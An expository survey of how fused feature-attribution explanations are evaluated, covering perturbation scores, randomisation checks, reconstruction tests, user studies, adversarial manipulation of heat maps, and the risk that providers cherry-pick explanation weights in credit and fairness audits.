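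The deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a baseline in order of their attribution scores, while the insertion test starts with only the baseline and restores the pixels in that order. Both tests assume that the baseline carries no information and that the network's output is still meaningful when the image is partly replaced.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found problems with both assumptions. With most of the baselines they tried, the model still confidently predicted a class when the baseline filled the whole image. They also used the network's internal features to measure how far each altered image lay from the training data. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, while most of the deletion score came from more familiar images. A high insertion score may therefore mainly show that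 a heat map quickly restores a recognisable picture.

Existing baselines that removed more information also produced stranger images. Filling the gaps with a generative model does not solve this, because if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model replaces the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead optimise an image until the activations just before the network's last layer are zero. This gives a better trade-off, but each network then has a different baseline image.

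*H-Sets* (2026) and *Smaller is Better* (2025) both prefer ROAD to insertion and deletion because ROAD estimates removed pixels from their neighbours, which keeps the altered images closer to real ones. ROAD treats anything the neighbouring pixels can predict as carrying no information. This is reasonable for fine detail but not for broad areas of colour. For example, if a few pixels of snow are removed, ROAD fills them in with more snow.

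ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked features from the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model is trained on images with gaps, so its accuracy doesn't fall merely because the gaps are unfamiliar. But ROAR measures what a different model can learn from the remaining features. Suppose two features are always equal and the original model uses only one of them. After ROAR removes that feature, the retrained model can use the other and lose no accuracy, so a correct attribution gets a poor score.

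ROAR also needs an explanation for every training image. At the speed Decker and colleagues report for ResNet18, finding weights for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 11 days when tuning for faithfulness and 111 days when tuning for robustness, before any retraining.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023) instead included altered images in the model's original training. This and other changes to the training made benchmarks of explanation methods more consistent, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters. Like training for agreement, this approach changes the model being explained.

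### Scores that contradict each other

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, presented at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR 2026. They tested the methods on three networks: ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, and explained only correct predictions. They ranked the methods on each of six scores and averaged the ranks.

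The table shows five of the methods on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, with ranks in brackets. PIC restores regions of a blurred photograph and tracks the network's confidence. Guided IG is a version of Integrated Gradients that adapts its path to the gradients.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower) | PIC (higher) | Infidelity (lower) | Sensitivity (lower) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
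| Guided backpropagation | 0.368 (5) | 0.056 (4) | 0.619 (4) | 0.080 (2) | 0.223 (4) | 3.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 (1) | 0.165 (11) | 0.724 (1) | 0.081 (3) | 0.575 (10) | 4.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 (2) | 0.083 (9) | 0.621 (3) | 0.075 (1) | 0.773 (11) | 4.83 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 (9) | 0.073 (7) | 0.624 (2) | 0.090 (11) | 0.000 (1) | 5.33 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 (7) | 0.038 (1) | 0.401 (10) | 0.082 (4) | 0.363 (6) | 6.33 |

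Grad-CAM ranks best of the 11 methods on insertion and worst on deletion. Its ranks on the six scores have a standard deviation of 4.72, so its mean rank of 4.50 doesn't describe its performance on any of them. Averaging ranks over conflicting scores has the same weakness as averaging conflicting explanations.

The shape of the maps is one likely reason for the conflict. Grad-CAM highlights a compact blob. Restoring it brings back a recognisable part of the object, but deleting it leaves the rest of the photograph intact. Deleting the scattered pixels of a finer map damages texture throughout the image. A fused map that includes Grad-CAM may therefore score better on insertion and worse on deletion for reasons that have little to do with what the network uses.

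The mean ranks are fragile. The sixth score, AIC, is supposed to measure whether the restored image is classified correctly, but its values in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* are identical to those of PIC for every method. Two different measurements would be very unlikely to match for every method, yet the mean counts both. Counting them once would drop Grad-CAM from second place to a three-way tie for third. The main paper also gives Grad-CAM a mean rank of 2.67 in this setting, which does not match the published scores. Ranking also exaggerates small differences, such as those among the 11 infidelity values, which all lie between 0.075 and 0.090.

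Two scores can also disagree without either being faulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity and two other common scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only a selected set of features is kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when that set is removed, so higher is better.

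Suppose a model scores film reviews by giving 0.8 if "superb" or "excellent" appears and adding 0.2 if "enjoyed" appears. For a review that contains all three words, the model outputs 1.

| Selected word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| "enjoyed" | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

"Superb" is the better explanation when judged by sufficiency, because that word alone is nearly enough to support the prediction. But "enjoyed" is better when judged by comprehensiveness, because no other word can replace it, whereas "excellent" can replace "superb".

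Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not fully defined until someone decides what the explanation is meant to show about the model, and that the score should depend on how people will use the explanation. For instance, a refused applicant who wants to know what to fix needs reasons whose removal would change the result, and comprehensiveness is closer to measuring that. Choosing a score is harder for a fused explanation because the methods it combines are often meant to show different things.

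### The circularity objection

A score that replaces features with a particular baseline tends to favour methods that use the same baseline. Han and colleagues observed this on their life expectancy network, and Picard and colleagues derived it for linear models. If deletion sets pixels to zero, the best order ranks them by their contributions $w_i x_i$, which gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all return. If deletion adds noise, the best order depends only on the slopes $w_i$.

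The function $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ outputs 8 at $(1, 5)$. There, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes 5, while their slopes are 3 and 1. The deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each deletion step.

| Removal | $x_1$ first | $x_2$ first | Winning order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | contributions |
| Lower by 0.5 on average | 6.5 + 6 = 12.5 | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 | slopes |

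Picard and colleagues state the second result for noise between 0 and 1. Such noise would raise this output, so the order that minimises the score is the reverse of the slope order. The ranking still depends only on the slopes, so the objection still applies.

The same problem appears in large networks. In a test of more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with 2,000 photographs, changing the baseline changed how the methods ranked by deletion score. Insertion rankings were more stable, which Picard and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar images at the start of the test. An earlier paper had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the result still depended on the baseline.

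In credit scoring, the method that produces an explanation can also guarantee it the highest possible quality score. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. It calculates Shapley values against an approved reference applicant and names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that no other notice of the same length can do better on a particular faithfulness score that uses the same reference applicant and the same Shapley weights.

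The objection applies to optimised explanations because they are tuned on the same measures used to judge them. The method in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, and the paper then evaluates it by the difference between those areas, though it uses two kinds of perturbation as a precaution. Decker and colleagues both tune their weights on infidelity and report infidelity. They evaluate on new trials, which rules out weights that merely fit the noise in the first 50 trials but does not remove any bias in the score itself.

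#### Gains on other scores

The best reply is that tuned fusion also improved scores that were not used in the tuning. How much this proves depends on how different those scores were from the ones that were used. Replacing the blur with zeros or the mean colour changes only the fill and keeps the same formula and random patches. Faithfulness correlation uses the same two quantities as infidelity but correlates them instead of squaring their difference. The extra stability scores are closely related to sensitivity. The gains on all of these scores show that the weights did not depend on one particular fill or formula.

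ROAD is a more distant test because it depends on how the explanation ranks the pixels. The table shows the change in the network's confidence after ROAD removed the top-ranked pixels, so a more negative number is better.

| Explanation of ResNet18 | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for robustness | −3.36 | −5.48 | −7.17 |
| Guided backpropagation | −3.09 | −4.86 | −6.31 |
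| Tuned for faithfulness | −2.66 | −4.50 | −6.12 |
| Plain mean | −2.21 | −3.98 | −5.68 |

The explanation tuned for faithfulness beat the plain mean on the top-ranked pixels, but not over the full range from 10 to 90 per cent. It did worse at every step than guided backpropagation and than an explanation tuned for robustness instead. The robust explanation may have done well partly because it included guided backpropagation, which had the lowest average sensitivity of the methods combined and so probably received much of the weight.

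The circularity objection is therefore weaker against tuned fusion than against a method tested only on the score it optimizes. But all of these scores come from perturbing the input to the same trained network, and none of them measures whether the explanation depends on what the network has learned.

### Maps that score well without the model

Nobody would offer a constant heat map as an explanation, despite its zero sensitivity, but fusion can move towards one. Let $c$ be a constant map and mix it with an ordinary attribution:

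$$\phi^{\lambda}(x) = (1-\lambda)\,\phi(x) + \lambda c.$$

A small change in the input affects only the first term, so the sensitivity falls to $1-\lambda$ times its former value, or half when $\lambda = 0.5$. If $c$ gives every pixel the same score, the order of the pixels doesn't change, so the deletion, insertion and ROAD results don't either. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture looks twice as robust, though it contains no new information about the model.

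Normalisation determines whether this trick works. Rescaling the mixed map to run from 0 to 1 restores the original map and cancels the gain. If every map already has a maximum of 1, dividing the mixed map by its largest score changes nothing, so the gain remains. A constant map does affect infidelity, because it predicts changes in output that do not occur, which is a good reason to tune for both properties together.

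Lower sensitivity can also be a real improvement. Sarpong and Commey report that smoothing an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its maximum sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. But high sensitivity can be correct. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at $(2, 2.05)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(2.1, 2.05)$, because $x_1$ sets the output at the first point and $x_2$ sets it at the second. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar object that existing scores fail to distinguish fragile explanations from a sensitive model, partly because they are computed without checking that the prediction stayed the same. Their benchmark excludes cases where it changed.

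The occlusion result in the workshop benchmark is another reason to be cautious about quality scores. Occlusion had a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50 and the worst infidelity of all 11 methods. Determinism alone does not explain the zero, although Kowsar and colleagues attribute it to that, because the plain gradient is also deterministic and had a sensitivity of 0.477.

#### Randomisation checks

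Randomisation checks test directly whether an explanation depends on the model. Researchers scramble the network's weights layer by layer, or train it on random labels, and compare the resulting heat maps with those from the original network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that several popular methods produced similar-looking maps for the original and randomised networks. As a result, guided backpropagation became the standard example of a method that reflects the picture more than the network.

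Binder, Weber and colleagues published a paper in 2023 on the shortcomings of the layer-by-layer randomisation check, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the check in 2024. The check can expose a method that ignores the model, but an explanation can pass without being accurate. A map of fresh random noise passes, for example, because it changes completely every time. A sensitivity score would catch the random map, and the randomisation check would catch a constant one, so the two are more useful together.

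Guided backpropagation still scores well on other tests. In the 2026 benchmark, it had the best mean rank of the 11 methods on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, possibly because it outlines objects, and removing an object's outlines lowers the score of almost any classifier. On ViT-Base and CLIP, its insertion, deletion and PIC scores are identical to those of the plain gradient, probably because these networks do not use ReLU, the function whose backward pass guided backpropagation changes. The old finding therefore matters for convolutional networks, which most fusion experiments used, but may not apply to transformers.

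A fused map can also hide a member that fails the check. If scrambling the network's weights leaves the guided backpropagation map unchanged and completely replaces the Grad-CAM map, their average still changes by half. Someone who sees only the fused map may count that change as a pass. The check is more informative if it tests each member separately and recalculates any tuned fusion weights for the scrambled network. It also takes a lot of computation. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used 1,000 images for its faithfulness score but only 100 for its randomisation and robustness scores.

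### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that does not remove features. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. For SHAP and LIME on tabular data, the procedure is:

1. Explain several hundred training cases and, for each feature, plot its attribution against its value.
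2. Divide the values into 20 bins with about equal numbers of cases, average the attributions in each bin and join the averages to form a curve $c_j$.
3. Predict new cases by adding up the curves, $g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$, where $\alpha_0$ only sets the overall level.
4. Compare $g$ with the model's own predictions on data that the explanations did not use.

The result is an $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP scored 0.798, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. Accumulated local effects, which adds up small changes within narrow ranges of a feature, scored 0.713. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, every method's score fell below zero.

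#### The control for the binning step

Binning could give SHAP and LIME an unfair advantage, because they need it to produce curves and the other two methods don't. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own predictions in the same way, without using attributions. Each control curve contains the full effect of every correlated feature, so they fitted one coefficient per curve. They did the same for the other methods to keep the comparison fair.

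The control scored 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP, 0.806 for accumulated local effects and 0.805 for partial dependence. SHAP's attributions therefore add something beyond the binning, but only 0.042. LIME with fitted coefficients scored 0.762, which is lower than the control, although Selbæk and Hammer write that the control scores below every explanation method. The comparison therefore does not show that LIME's attributions add anything.

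#### Damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the quality scores. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, and recorded the fraction of cases in which each score ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Score | Light noise | Shuffled values | Mean over four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
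| Induced predictor | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

Sparseness and complexity usually ranked the damaged explanation above the intact one, because noise tends to inflate a few features, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. This matters for the fusion methods that use complexity as a target. Sensitivity did well because noise makes curves jagged. The test didn't include flattened curves, which would have lower sensitivity and carry less information than the intact explanation.

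Infidelity ranked the shuffled explanation above the intact one in about two thirds of cases. This version of the score adds Gaussian noise to the features, so it measures how well an explanation matches the model's slopes, while SHAP scores are contributions. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 5)$, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ gives the correct contributions $(3, 5)$ an infidelity of $16\sigma^2$ and the swapped contributions $(5, 3)$ only $8\sigma^2$. If features were set to zero instead, the correct contributions would have an infidelity of zero. Decker and colleagues blur patches, which is closer to setting features to zero, so the result may not apply to their weights, which are tuned on infidelity.

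#### Applying the test to fused explanations

Selbæk and Hammer did not test a fused explanation, but their procedure could test one on tabular data. If the weights are fixed and every member uses the same cases and bins, each step is linear, so the fused explanation's predictor is the weighted average of its members' predictors. The decomposition of squared error then applies exactly. A plain average of SHAP (0.798) and LIME (0.540) would score at least their mean, 0.669, regardless of the quality of either method. The average would have to score higher than SHAP's 0.798 to support fusion.

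Even that might not be enough. LIME's curves are too flat because its fitting procedure shrinks the coefficients. If SHAP's curves are too steep on some datasets, averaging them with LIME's would improve the score merely by flattening them. Flattening SHAP's curves by the same amount without LIME would show whether LIME contributed anything more.

The test also needs signed scores in the units of the model's output. Fused explanations lose the signs if they take absolute values, and the units if they rescale each case separately. The test would correctly penalise them as descriptions of the output, although their rankings might still be useful. The test is also hard to apply to photographs, because the top-left pixel can show sky in one picture and a dog's ear in the next, so its scores across pictures do not form a meaningful curve.

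Interactions also limit the score, because the induced predictor only adds up single-feature curves. For $f = x_1x_2$, with independent features that average zero, marginal SHAP gives each feature a score of $x_1x_2/2$. These are the correct SHAP values, but they average zero in every bin, so both curves are flat and the induced predictor scores zero. Selbæk and Hammer therefore report how much of a model the best sum of single-feature curves could reproduce. When the features are independent, this helps distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no such sum can describe. On their real datasets, where features are correlated, 48 per cent of the results for methods other than partial dependence exceeded this supposed limit.

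## Whether fused explanations help users and resist manipulation

Quality scores don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone make a better decision. An accurate explanation could confuse people, and a fused explanation could be useful even if its attribution scores have no exact meaning. One argument for fusion is that people need a way to settle conflicts between methods. Krishna and colleagues studied how practitioners settle them now.

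The online study by Krishna and colleagues had 25 participants (the paper says 24 in one place), 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. The researchers picked pairs that disagreed strongly, and participants described 68 per cent of them as mostly or completely disagreeing. Anyone who saw a disagreement could then choose one of the two methods to rely on or answer "it depends".

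Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7.0 per cent. Their main reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33 per cent), a better match with their intuition (32 per cent) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent). Relying on intuition is risky when the aim is to find faults, because a correct explanation of a faulty model may look wrong.

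Fourteen participants said they also faced such conflicts at work. Seven used a personal rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to decide, and the other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86 per cent used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, which is 12 of the 14 people.

Practitioners evidently lack a good rule, but the study does not show that fusion would give them one. None of the prompts included a combined explanation, and combining explanations is not among the strategies the paper reports.

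### What experts think of heat maps

Researchers have hardly tested fused explanations on people. Most of the evidence consists of experts' opinions, and nearly all of it concerns single methods.

One exception is a fused map for skin disease. Alzu'bi, Al Khateeb and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning for Differentiating Vitiligo and Postinflammatory Hypopigmentation*, trained a network on 332 photographs to distinguish two conditions that both cause pale patches. They rescaled Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged them with equal weights. They report that the fused maps were clinically meaningful for 65 of 66 images (98.48 per cent).

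This result would support fusion only if the three separate maps did worse by the same standard. It also gives little evidence about whether the maps help doctors catch mistakes, because a map centred on the pale patch looks sensible whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. The network was 94.88 per cent accurate, so it would misdiagnose about three images in 66. If the 66 images were typical, at least two of the maps counted as meaningful probably accompanied a wrong diagnosis.

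Pirie applied robustness-weighted fusion to oil and gas industry data and reports that reducing disagreement can help detect false alerts. The evaluation used infidelity and disagreement scores, and user studies were still being planned. In a separate experiment on recognising pain in newborns, Pirie compared Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with maps of where people looked. The maps agreed more on whole facial regions, such as the nose and mouth, than on pixels, but this experiment did not fuse them.

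Studies of single methods suggest what a fused map would have to improve. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (2020), 14 eye clinicians rated maps from 13 methods on 60 retinal scans. Deep Taylor, a relative of LRP, had the highest median rating, 3.85, while the plain gradient's medians were between 2.5 and 2.7. Ratings for SHAP varied widely. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, most of the 26 medical experts preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. They wanted more accurate and detailed maps, and were neutral on whether the maps increased their trust.

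The seven clinicians in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) were more critical. The "fusion" in that title happens inside the diagnostic model and does not combine explanation methods. The clinicians said the heat maps were "very broad and generic" and marked irrelevant areas. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

Averaging could make this complaint worse, because fused maps are often less sparse than the maps they combine. But it may also weaken marks that only one method makes. Only a test with clinicians could determine which effect matters more.

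Some medical papers use several explanation methods without checking the quality of the explanations. The review *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes a study of kidney scans that applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. The study reported that the explanations could improve clinicians' acceptance, but it did not measure whether they were faithful or stable. Greater acceptance is also a doubtful goal, because doctors should accept a model's correct diagnoses and reject its wrong ones.

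### How explanations affect decisions

Experiments on decision-making give some idea of when a fused explanation might help or harm users. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a medical imaging study, explanations improved people's performance when a correct explanation came with correct AI advice, or a poor explanation came with wrong advice. They harmed performance when the two did not match, for example when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors.

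A fusion method that makes every map look plausible could therefore help users when the model is right but harm them when it is wrong, by removing a useful warning. The risk is greatest for fusers trained on human masks.

Visible inconsistency can usefully warn people that an answer may be wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with wrong answers significantly less often when the explanation was inconsistent. They still agreed 69.7 per cent of the time, so the warning was far from enough. These were written explanations, and people may notice a contradiction in a text more easily than a difference between two heat maps.

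Conflicting explanations also have drawbacks. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave people one explanation based on an article's content and another based on social information, and the two sometimes conflicted. Some participants examined the reasoning more critically, while others used the explanations to confirm what they already believed. A few could not reconcile the two. A fused explanation would spare users this difficulty, but it would also remove the conflict that prompted some of them to look more closely.

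The closest comparison between a blended answer and an open report of disagreement comes from debates between AI agents. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026), 33 people compared summaries of such debates. Two thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic. For a debate that ended in stalemate, however, participants rated their trust in a report of the disagreement at 3.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.45 for a report with an invented compromise. In another scenario, they trusted both about equally.

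This is only an analogy, because averaging SHAP and LIME scores does not produce a false statement that the methods agree. But a single list of scores can give that impression if it omits how much the methods differed. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues regard agreement across methods as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique. To weigh that evidence, users need to see how much the methods agree and know whether the methods are closely related.

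Fused explanations could be tested directly on users. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* divided 501 people into groups that saw different kinds of explanation while deciding, with an AI's help, whether to pick mushrooms. In general, similar example images improved decisions most, ahead of Grad-CAM maps and descriptions of visual concepts. The same design could compare a fused map with the best of the individual maps it combines, with all of those maps side by side, and with no explanation. It would need enough wrong predictions to measure whether people catch them.

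A user study of fused explanations might not need a very large sample. A power analysis for *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), which studied explanations from models that disagree, found that 40 people in each of four groups were enough to test its hypothesis. But a fused map might differ only slightly from the best of the maps it combines, and detecting a small difference takes more people.

### Misleading a heat map by altering the image

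An attacker can alter an image so slightly that it looks the same and gets the same prediction, but has a very different heat map. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested whether averaging heat maps from several methods makes this harder, using the network VGG16 and 100 images. Their fused map, AGG-Mean, was the mean of the normalised maps from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP.

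Changes designed to mislead one method carried over poorly to another. For example, when Rieger and Hansen altered images to mislead guided backpropagation, the LRP maps changed much less in the intended direction. An attacker who does not know which method the user will apply is therefore at a disadvantage.

They then assumed that the attacker knew all the members and targeted the average itself. The attacker tried to make each heat map resemble the map of a different image. The second and third columns of the table show how much closer the attack brought the map to that target, so lower is better. In a separate test, the attacker tried to clear the centre of the map. The last column shows how much of the original relevance remained.

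| Explanation | Increase in correlation with the target | Increase in overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Relevance that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14% |

The average was harder to manipulate than any single method on all three measures. Rieger and Hansen suggest that combining different methods smooths out the abrupt changes in the gradient that such attacks exploit. However, the attacks still removed 86 per cent of the relevance in the centre, so the protection was far from complete.

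The comparison has limits besides its single network and small number of images. Rieger and Hansen neither included Grad-CAM in the average nor compared the average with it, because they focused on methods already known to be vulnerable. A single Grad-CAM map might have resisted the attack as well as the average did. The attacks on the average also changed the images only about half as much as those on the plain gradient. Rieger and Hansen take this as further support for averaging, but it could also mean that the attack on the average was less aggressive. Comparing the methods at equal amounts of image change would distinguish between these possibilities.

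The most important limit is that the attacker could change the image but not the network's weights. Rieger and Hansen cite earlier work in which attackers who could change the weights misled all the explanation methods studied. One of their motivating examples is a company that wants to hide discrimination in hiring. Such a company usually controls its model, so this experiment does not show that averaging would expose the discrimination.

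### Choosing the convenient explanation

A company can also mislead people without altering the image or the model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a company can get an explanation that is convenient but still technically correct. It can switch to another method, change a method's settings, or rerun a method that uses random samples until the result suits it.

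They illustrate this with a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. Nine of the ten algorithms they ran found changes to the applicant's data that would reverse the refusal. One algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed nearly everything, including sex and age. By switching algorithms, the provider could include any feature in the explanation.

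The provider may want to hide discrimination, avoid blame for an accident or steer customers towards a profitable product. Goethals and colleagues distinguish these cases from cooperative ones, such as a company debugging its own model, where several explanations can be useful.

Fusion with a fixed rule would remove some of this freedom, but a free choice of members and weights gives it back. Suppose two methods explain a refused loan with the scores in the first and last rows of this table:

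| Weight on method 1 | Postcode | Income | Debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | postcode |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | income |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | debt |

Neither method ranks income first, but the fused explanation does for any weight between 0.25 and 0.75. With fusion, a bank that wants to avoid mentioning the postcode can name either debt or income. If two methods give a feature scores with opposite signs, some choice of weights makes its fused score zero.

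Fusion also greatly increases the number of explanations to choose from. Ten methods give ten single explanations but 1,023 equal-weight averages, one for each non-empty subset, and varying the weights or the normalisation adds more. Goethals and colleagues point out that switching between kinds of explanation may attract attention because the output looks different. A fused explanation has the same format whatever its weights are, so a change of weights is harder to notice.

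Decker and colleagues calculate the weights from a quality score, which prevents a provider from setting them by hand. The provider can still choose which explanations to combine, the score and the random trials. New trials could give different weights, so the provider could repeat the calculation and keep the most convenient result.

In the short term, Goethals and colleagues want regulation to require full disclosure of the explanation method and its settings. In the longer term, they call for independent audits and public standards on which method to use in which situation. For a fused explanation, useful disclosure would have to cover the component methods, their baselines, the normalisation, the weighting rule and the random seeds. If the provider fixes these before seeing any cases and also shares the separate attributions, an auditor can recalculate the result and see information lost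 in the average.

### Fused attributions in fairness audits

The choice of weights already affects a proposed fairness measure. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses a weighted average of SHAP and LIME to check whether a model's explanations are equally stable for different groups of people. It defines groups by combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, because a model can look fair on each attribute separately and still treat people with one combination badly.

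For each person $x$, they create $K$ slightly altered records $x^{(k)}$ and compare the fused explanations:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{1 + \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^{(k)})\|}.$$

A stability score of 1 means the explanation did not change. The method averages the scores within each group, adjusts the results for small groups, and calculates a disparity score that concentrates on the pairs containing the least stable groups. On data about reoffending, an ordinary network scored 0.73 for one of four groups and 0.85 to 0.88 for the others. A model selected for accuracy, equal outcomes and low disparity scored 0.89 to 0.92 across all four groups.

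The weights can be "user-specified or optimized", and they change the audit's result. On the Adult census data, SHAP alone gave the highest disparity. An equal mix of SHAP and LIME gave a value between the two separate results, but below their mean. Popoola and Sheppard see this as evidence that fusion stabilises explanations, and describe the adjustable weights as a way to adapt the audit to different applications. But a company under audit could lower its disparity score by moving weight from SHAP to LIME, without changing the model or any decision.

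Equal stability is also a narrow definition of fairness. Popoola and Sheppard introduce their measure with an example of two approved loan applicants. The model assesses one by income and credit history and the other by postcode and debt. If both explanations are equally stable, the formula gives both applicants the same score despite the difference in reasoning.

People can also use attributions to look for bias themselves. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), annotators judged the bias of hate-speech predictions using individual attribution methods. They identified bias better from occlusion scores without signs than from the same scores with signs. Fusion methods that take absolute values remove the signs, and this may therefore harm performance on this task less than the lost information suggests, although the experiment did not include a fused explanation.

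For individual decisions, intervening on the model can be more informative than any attribution. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) separates legitimate qualifications from features that may stand in for a protected characteristic, then changes only the stand-in features and checks whether the hiring decision changes. Attribution size alone did not identify the decisions that bias had changed.

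Suppose, for example, that a model accepts job applicants who score above zero. One applicant scores 3 after losing 1 point because of a postcode, and another scores −0.1 after losing 0.2 points, also because of a postcode. The first has the larger attribution but would get the job either way, while the second would get it without the penalty. Fusing normalised attributions makes it harder to tell which penalty changed the decision, because the attributions are no longer in the same units as the threshold.
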